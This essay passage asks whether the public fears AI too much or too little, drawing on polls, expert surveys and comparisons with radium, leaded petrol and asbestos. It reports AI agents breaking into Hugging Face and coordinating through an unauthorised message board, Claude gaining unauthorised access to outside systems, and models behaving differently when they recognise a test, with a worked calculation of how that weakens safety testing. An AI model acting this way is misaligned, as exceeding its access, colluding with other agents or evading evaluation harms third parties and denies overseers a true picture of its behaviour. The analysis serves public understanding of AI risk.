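Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed the idea. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

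Support for a halt is much less certain, because it depends on the alternatives:

- Quinnipiac offered four choices. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.
- Public First offered two. Forty-eight per cent said that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue.
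- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety.

Many people who choose a pause over full speed would evidently prefer something milder. Politicians who cite the highest of these figures as a mandate for a ban read too much into it. So do those who cite the lowest as evidence that the public is content, since 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop.

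As with fences along a railway, people can want safety standards without thinking that a disaster is likely.

### People who worry and use it anyway

More than a billion people use AI. Some are evidently worried about it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026, which Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, report, 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI and 40% used it regularly. Even if every person who was not worried was a regular user, there would have to be some overlap:

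73% + 40% − 100% = 13%

At least 13% of Americans must therefore both worry about AI and use it regularly, and the real share is probably much higher. Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it.

One reason is that people judge AI's effect on society separately from its effect on themselves. In the October poll that ABC News describes, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. A student may find a chatbot helpful with her essay and still think that a million students using chatbots will learn less. People also distinguish between tasks. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found Americans most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides insurance claims. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with the use of AI in diagnosis and treatment.

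Giving up a chatbot would also do little to protect a worried person. Someone who stopped drinking radium water protected their own bones, but someone who deletes a chatbot loses its benefits and is just as exposed to mass unemployment, fake news or a rogue AI. People's use of AI is therefore even weaker evidence that they are calm about it than ticket sales were for railways, since people who feared a train crash could avoid one by staying at home.

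King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people in a British study deliberately limit how much they use AI, largely because they worry about privacy and security.

Familiarity with AI does not seem to consistently raise or lower fear of it. YouGov (2026) found in March that 62% of Americans who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all Americans. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. In an older YouGov poll, however, 63% of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Frequent users may have better understood what the models could do, or may just have read more about them.

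### AI's perceived risks and benefits

The big polls don't use the psychologists' scales for dread and unfamiliarity, so it is hard to compare AI with nuclear power or X-rays. Some studies come close. In 2025 Philipp Brauner and colleagues published a survey in which 1,100 people in Germany rated 71 possible developments in AI, in fields from medicine to warfare. On the whole they thought the developments likely, risky and not very beneficial. Across the 71 developments, perceived risk and perceived benefit together accounted for 96.5% of the variation in how much people valued each one, with benefit mattering more than risk.

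If that is right, a company might win people over more easily by making AI useful than by making it safe, which is worrying if the danger is real. But the 96.5% comes from averaged ratings, so the pattern is probably much weaker in any one person. Age, sex and politics also predict individual views poorly. A Clearer Thinking study comparing 16 worries about AI found that demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned people were.

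University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) is more informative about unfamiliarity. It found that 69.5% of Americans agreed that AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Many Americans seem to regard AI as unpredictable, which is part of what the unfamiliarity scales measure. Yet 45.4% thought it would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% thought it would make life worse. People seem to answer more hopefully when asked about AI in science than when asked about AI in daily life.

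Some critics say the extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or praised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

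The October poll is consistent with this result, since respondents still ranked hacking and job losses far above extinction after weeks of apocalyptic news. But reading headlines takes only a minute, and the experiments cannot show whether legislators and newspapers neglect one danger when they spend their limited time and space on another.

### Experts and the public

In 2025 Pew compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 experts, whom it had found through AI conferences. Both groups had answered in the second half of 2024:

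| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Regulation will not go far enough | 56% | 58% |

The first three rows are not evidence that the public fears AI too much. The second row compares answers about different people, so an AI researcher who expects to benefit and a truck driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving truck may both be right.

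Knowing how a model works also does not make someone an authority on employment, which depends on what employers, customers and governments do. People who think a technology is harmful are less likely to make a career of it, so a sample of AI experts probably leans towards optimism even if every member is honest. Despite their relative optimism, the experts were about as dissatisfied with regulation as everyone else.

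Experts disagree so widely about the risk of extinction from AI that there is no single expert view to compare with the public's. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the wording of the question, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. These answers are three years old, and many of the researchers have presumably changed their minds since.

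### Can anyone say that the public is wrong?

Researchers can already check some public fears of AI against evidence. Experimental evidence supports the 81% of Britons who mentioned the difficulty of recognising fake news. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that people who tried to tell photographs of real faces from AI-made ones were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Americans who see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems also have evidence for their concern, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, as the evaluator METR reported. Both dangers are real, but because "high risk" is not a number, neither finding shows that the public fears them the right amount.

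Economists can partly check predictions of job losses by measuring hiring now, but the 71% who expect fewer jobs were predicting the next 20 years, so nobody can judge that forecast until the 2040s. Even then, judging it will be difficult because economists will have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI.

With extinction, even the direction of error is unknown. Suppose (the number is invented) that the public puts the chance at 10%. If the true chance is 1%, or if it is 30%, the error F − R is:

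10 − 1 = +9 points

10 − 30 = −20 points

Some serious researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% and others put it below, so the public could be far too frightened or not nearly frightened enough. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't settle the question, just as ten healthy years didn't show that an insulation worker had escaped harm from asbestos. Even a century without a catastrophe wouldn't settle it if precautions were the reason.

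One can still criticise the 17% of Americans who told Public First that the danger is "almost certain", because they are claiming to know something that most researchers do not. The same criticism applies to anyone who is certain that there is no danger.

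## Which of these features frontier AI has

Nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI is, so surveys cannot show whether the public fears it too much or too little. But one can compare the features of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, with the features that went with too much or too little fear of past technologies.

Which of these features frontier AI has depends on the danger. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager has little in common with a fall in hiring, and people could easily fear the first too much and the second too little. Most worries about AI fall under four hazards: harm to chatbot users, damage to jobs and learning, crime and hacking, and a catastrophe caused by misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

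### Who holds the evidence

Of the features in the older cases, control of the evidence is the most likely to have kept fear too low. AI developers have a great deal of control over the evidence on misaligned systems. They keep the transcripts of what their models did, use models they have not released, and write the main assessments of the danger themselves.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment to be low. The company had previously called it "very low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters covering known chemical and biological weapons.

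In October, METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, even if the report's conclusion was right.

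Anthropic could have vetoed this review but removed nothing from it. U.S. Radium, by contrast, sent the state an altered version of its Harvard investigators' report.

In November Anthropic used its right to remove information from a METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That explanation may well be sincere, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger, unlike publishing measurements of lead in people's blood. METR was free to tell readers that evidence was missing, but they still have to take its word for the conclusions.

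METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A developer can also be unaware of incidents involving its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR came across a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. There is no sign that anyone had hidden the January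 case, but the company might have missed it if an outsider had not wanted the transcripts.

Companies can also describe such cases too favourably. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

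Still, frontier developers disclose the kind of information about themselves that makers of lead and asbestos products kept quiet. Mowshowitz lists such disclosures in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Sumner Simpson, the asbestos executive who thought "the less said" the better, probably would not have published that. Outside criticism also has some effect. After reviewing part of an earlier Anthropic report in May, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

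Developers have less control over the evidence on hazards other than misalignment. Governments and payroll companies count jobs, so economists can study employment without an AI company's permission. Victims, police and security firms have evidence of computer crime, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models itself. The evidence on chatbot harm is more like that on misalignment, because the companies keep the conversations. But a court can order them to hand over those conversations, as courts did with asbestos makers' letters.

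### Incidents that everyone saw

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, then examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had thought only one or two agents were responsible.

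The older cases suggest that such a sudden and public event should produce too much fear rather than too little, but the break-in was sudden and public only after somebody noticed it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The outside investigators examined events only up to 13 July, so the public depends on OpenAI's own report for what happened next. Nobody died in the break-in, whereas the deaths of five men at Bayway turned leaded petrol into a scandal. An incident can show that AI systems will do things nobody asked for without showing how likely they are to do something catastrophic.

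The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. Britain's railway accident returns served much the same purpose, but William Farr needed death certificates to find out how many deaths the returns had missed. There is no equivalent of a death certificate for cases where an AI agent misbehaves on a company's private computers.

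Harm to chatbot users has also become very public. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. California sued in November over the Hugging Face attack, according to the *Los Angeles Times*'s *California sues OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

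A suicide is sudden, but a chatbot's part in it is hard to see. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If a billion chatbot users died at that rate, there would be:

1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000 suicides a year

That is the number to expect if chatbots had no effect. If they raised or lowered the rate by 1%, they would cause or prevent 900 deaths a year, and national statistics could not detect the change. In all three scenarios, a reporter could find enough true and terrible cases to fill a newspaper for years, so the cases alone cannot show whether the public fears chatbots too much. A court can decide whether a company was careless with one teenager, but measuring the total effect would require a large comparison of similar people who did and did not use chatbots.

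### Jobs and learning

The effects on work and education are slower and more diffuse, and the first studies disagree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that French employers have hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. The news site Head Topics reports that a Statistics Canada study found hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something else was at least partly responsible there.

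Trials of AI tutors vary even more. The last column of this table shows where an average student would end up among 100 students who had been taught the usual way:

| Trial reported in 2026 | Effect on scores or grades | Average student's new position (100 = best) |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks of lessons led by teachers | +0.26 standard deviations | About 60th |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | Small gains, much like those without the AI tutor | Hardly changed |
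| An American university, 30 instructors | −0.37 standard deviations | About 36th |

The best result comes from *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), in which Google DeepMind tested its own company's tutor. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the trial, though it doesn't make the result wrong. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low found that pupils in the Tennessee schools seldom used the tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same university course. The three trials tested different tools on students of different ages, so an average of their results would be of little use to a parent.

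Harm to learning looks more like leaded petrol than the other hazards do. A student who has a chatbot write an essay benefits that evening, while any loss of skill appears much later and has many possible causes. The comparison suggests that people would worry too little about this harm.

Some 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce employment, although by the same reasoning we would expect them to be calm about jobs. One explanation is that AI companies advertise the effect people fear, by telling investors and employers that their products can do people's work. The makers of leaded petrol, by contrast, kept the word "lead" out of their company's name.

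### The weaker features

The remaining features had less support in the older cases. People who stand to gain from publicising AI's dangers include lawyers, security firms and workers who may be replaced. They also include the developers, which is unusual because Anthropic warns about the kind of product it sells, whereas Edison warned about his rivals' product. Mowshowitz describes a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that would have overridden a good deal of state law. Like Edison's, the company's warnings can be correct even if it would benefit from the rules it favours.

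Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, which should make them more easily alarmed by all four hazards. People mainly dread misaligned systems, because they have watched films about murderous machines for decades, and criminal misuse, because it could involve biological weapons. Amodei says that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models to make such weapons. Personal benefit reduces alarm, since someone who gets useful answers from a chatbot every day may find it hard to think of it as dangerous.

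The table shows whether each feature would tend to make people calm or alarmed:

| Feature | Chatbot harm | Jobs and learning | Crime and hacking | Misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers control the evidence | Calm, unless courts obtain it | Little effect | Little effect | Calm |
| Speed and visibility of harm | Mixed | Calm | Alarm | Mixed |
| Others gain by publicising it | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
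| Trust in those who vouch for it | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Resemblance to a dreaded danger | Unclear | Little effect | Alarm | Alarm |
| Personal benefit to users | Calm | Calm | Calm | Calm |
| Exposure chosen? | Calm for adults | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

Crime and hacking have the features of a hazard that people fear too much, or at least do not overlook. Misaligned systems have more features that lead to alarm than to calm, but control of the evidence, the most important feature in the older cases, leads to calm. Adding up the rows would be a mistake, because nobody knows how much each one should count.

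### Warnings from people who build it

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports both. In October Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

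Hardly anyone in a comparable position spoke up about radium or lead. The inventor of the radium paint warned one painter in passing. The public critics of leaded petrol, such as Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson, worked outside the industry. A warning from someone who earns a living from the product is unusually credible because it puts their income at risk.

However, it is less credible than it would be from a randomly chosen employee, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take a job making it safe, just as enthusiasts are more likely to become AI researchers. Some critics also think that talk of extinction is advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful. This explanation does not fit Coxon, who left the company and criticised it, and it fits Bengio even less.

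The first mark Mazur found in true warnings was an origin in ordinary research at a recognised institution, and the AI warnings only partly fit it. Hubinger and Bengio are scientists, but a personal estimate of the chance of extinction is not a research finding that colleagues can check, and a resignation statement is closer to a campaign than to research. The AI warnings also arrived amid a lot of other bad news about AI, whereas Mazur's true warnings more often appeared alone.

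Even the full benefit of a scientific source would not settle much. In an invented split that fitted Mazur's totals, such a source multiplied the odds that a warning was true by about 2.9. Suppose that two people hear the same scientist warn of extinction, and that one of them previously put the chance at 1% and the other at 10%:

1/99 × 2.9 ≈ 0.03, or a chance of about 3%

1/9 × 2.9 ≈ 0.32, or a chance of about 24%

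Both should worry more, but they still disagree by a factor of eight. Mazur's warnings also mostly concerned substances and machines already in use, whose effects scientists could later measure, while Hubinger is talking mainly about models that do not exist yet.

### The argument that it is only another panic

Many people who think that the public fears AI too much appeal to history. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, used the word "technopanic" for intense public, political and academic reactions to new media and technologies. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) is mainly about the internet, and traces the pattern through dime novels, comic books, films and video games. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the term to AI.

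The argument is roughly that people have repeatedly panicked about new technologies, that those fears now look silly, and that the fear of AI will probably look silly too because it resembles them.

Thierer's definition of a technopanic leaves open whether the danger is real. The 1924 uproar over leaded petrol would count as one, because it was an intense public, political and academic reaction to a technology, and lead went on to damage millions of children. For exaggeration, Thierer uses a separate term from two political scientists, "threat inflation", which means creating concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". Accusing someone of threat inflation requires such an analysis, which is missing for misaligned AI systems while developers hold most of the evidence.

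Whether past alarms suggest that a new one is false also depends on which examples are chosen. More than half of the postwar health alarms that Mazur studied were true, so someone who reasons from alarms in general should not expect a new one to be false. The alarms that seem amusing now were mostly about children's entertainment. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared them to alcoholics, whereas many parents today would be pleased if their children listened to radio plays.

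Chatbots and AI tutors belong fairly naturally in that series, and Preston's 1941 warning about radio is worth remembering when people call them addictive. Hacking and misaligned systems do not belong in it, because people in 1941 did not fear that radio would break into other systems.

Orben's main complaint also differs from Thierer's. In the cycle she describes, a new technology causes worry, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start again without a theory that would let them build on earlier work. By the time they have results, it is too late to guide policy, and people are worrying about something newer. She blames this partly on technological determinism, the belief that a technology affects everyone in the same way whatever people do with it. If she is right, governments will set policy on AI in schools before anyone has good evidence, and that policy could be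 too strict or too lax.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a cruder version of the argument. It calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong, including 1960s predictions of famine and 1970s predictions of an unsustainable population. Those disasters did not happen on the predicted scale, partly because plant breeders, some of them worried about famine, developed much higher-yielding wheat and rice. As with the millennium bug, the outcome does not show what would have happened if nobody had worried.

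In May 2023, ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* announced a report that placed the fear of AI within a predictable cycle, still rising towards its peak. It urged governments to hold off regulating. Pew's surveys allow a rough check. If the fear were going to fade quickly, they should show a decline by now, but Americans were as concerned in 2026 as in 2023. Three years may be too short for a fair test, since people took much longer to stop worrying about the radio.

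### The argument that AI is like asbestos

People who think the public fears AI too little like to compare it to asbestos. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, gave the fullest version of this comparison in the Berkman Klein Center's *Are We Already Living in a Tech Dystopia?* (2020). He said that companies build machine learning into other products where nobody notices it, that it spreads because it seems to work so well, that it is hard to remove, and that it may cause deep injury later. He returned to the idea in The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), where he said he was speaking as an optimist. His example was that when he chats with an airline's agent online, he cannot tell what mixture of person and machine is answering.

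The first two parts of the comparison are clearly right, but the third is only half right. Removing asbestos means sending people in masks into every building that contains it, whereas a company can withdraw an AI model from all its customers in an afternoon. But the company cannot recall a model whose files people have already downloaded, and a hospital that has reorganised its work around a model may struggle to do without it.

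The comparison with asbestos would have to prove the fourth feature, that the technology causes harm. By 1930 Merewether and Price had found scarred lungs in most of the long-serving asbestos workers they examined, but no comparable data exist for AI. Microwave ovens also spread because they worked well and also used something invisible, yet they turned out to be harmless in ordinary use. Choosing asbestos rather than the microwave as the comparison therefore assumes that AI will turn out to be harmful.

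In Pluralistic's *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls AI the asbestos that we are shovelling into the walls of our society. He dismisses the idea of a dangerous superintelligence and fears instead that salesmen will persuade employers to replace workers with AI that cannot do their jobs. When investors stop paying for the models, he argues, the AI will disappear, and the people who knew how to do the work will have retired or moved on.

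His claim that AI cannot do people's jobs has held up poorly. By October 2026, according to Calvin's list, Claude was leading 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. But the worry about lost skills still applies if that claim is wrong, because the better a model is, the more staff a firm can dismiss and the more it will depend on the company that supplies the model.

Insurance offers a more exact parallel, which neither man mentions. Life insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918, decades before governments protected those workers properly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as poised to exclude some or all uses of AI from firms' liability policies. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so their behaviour is worth watching. But they may refuse to cover a risk either because they believe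 it is large or because they have no idea how large it is. They regard the risks of AI as too broad, which sounds more like uncertainty about their size than a belief that they are large.

### Evidence about models that have already been replaced

Asbestos fibres were the same in 1964 as in 1930, so Irving Selikoff could learn about the danger to young workers by studying older ones. AI changes too quickly for this kind of study. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report was done quickly, yet it dealt with models from 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. Any study of how ten years of chatbots affect children will describe chatbots that nobody uses any more. Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to a blogger's summary of Anthropic's August report, models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests for automated research, so those tests could no longer measure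 further improvement.

Rapid change can also make AI safer. A developer can correct a fault in its next model within months, whereas the EPA took more than twenty years to remove lead from American petrol.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will arrive more slowly than its abilities, because the effects depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They want institutions to reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks.

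This argument is convincing for jobs and schools, where a model changes nothing until an employer or a teacher decides how to use it. If it is right, researchers will have more time to study those harms than the speed of new releases suggests. The argument is less reassuring about hacking, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for a bank to reorganise. Misaligned systems could also do damage before most institutions had adopted them. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test at the company that built them.

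### Systems that act

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas asbestos gives off the same dust whether or not a factory inspector is present. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 tasks that it treats as real, and never in a task that it recognises as a test. If it recognises no tests, 10,000 of them will reveal about ten cases. If it recognises 90% of them, only 1,000 tests are informative, and the chance that they reveal nothing is:

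(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 37%

The tester would then have 10,000 clean results and a model no safer than before.

An AI system can also mistake the real world for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the test to the real internet. Systems that act can also use one another's work, as the agents at OpenAI did on their message board. A thousand of them may therefore be more than a thousand times as dangerous as one, and the history of lead and radium does not help to estimate by how much.

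### An error that nobody survives

Thierer thinks people should generally deal with new technologies through experiment, learning and resilience, and restrict them only when those fail. That worked for railways and electric light, where engineers learned from each collision and electrocution, and the risk fell. It worked much less well for asbestos, because people learned the lessons decades late. If misaligned AI killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from it. If it killed a million people, the survivors could still change course.

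The possibility of extinction also biases the historical record. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 10% and the public believes exactly that. In nine out of ten possible futures, people survive and historians would conclude that the public had been too frightened, while in the tenth there would be no historians. For the same reason, no catalogue of past warnings can include a warning of human extinction that came true, so the fact that all such warnings have been wrong so far tells us very little.

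The one partial precedent is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Before the test, some physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and they calculated from physics they understood well that it could not. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models in July 2026 was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and developers are working hard to remove those limits.
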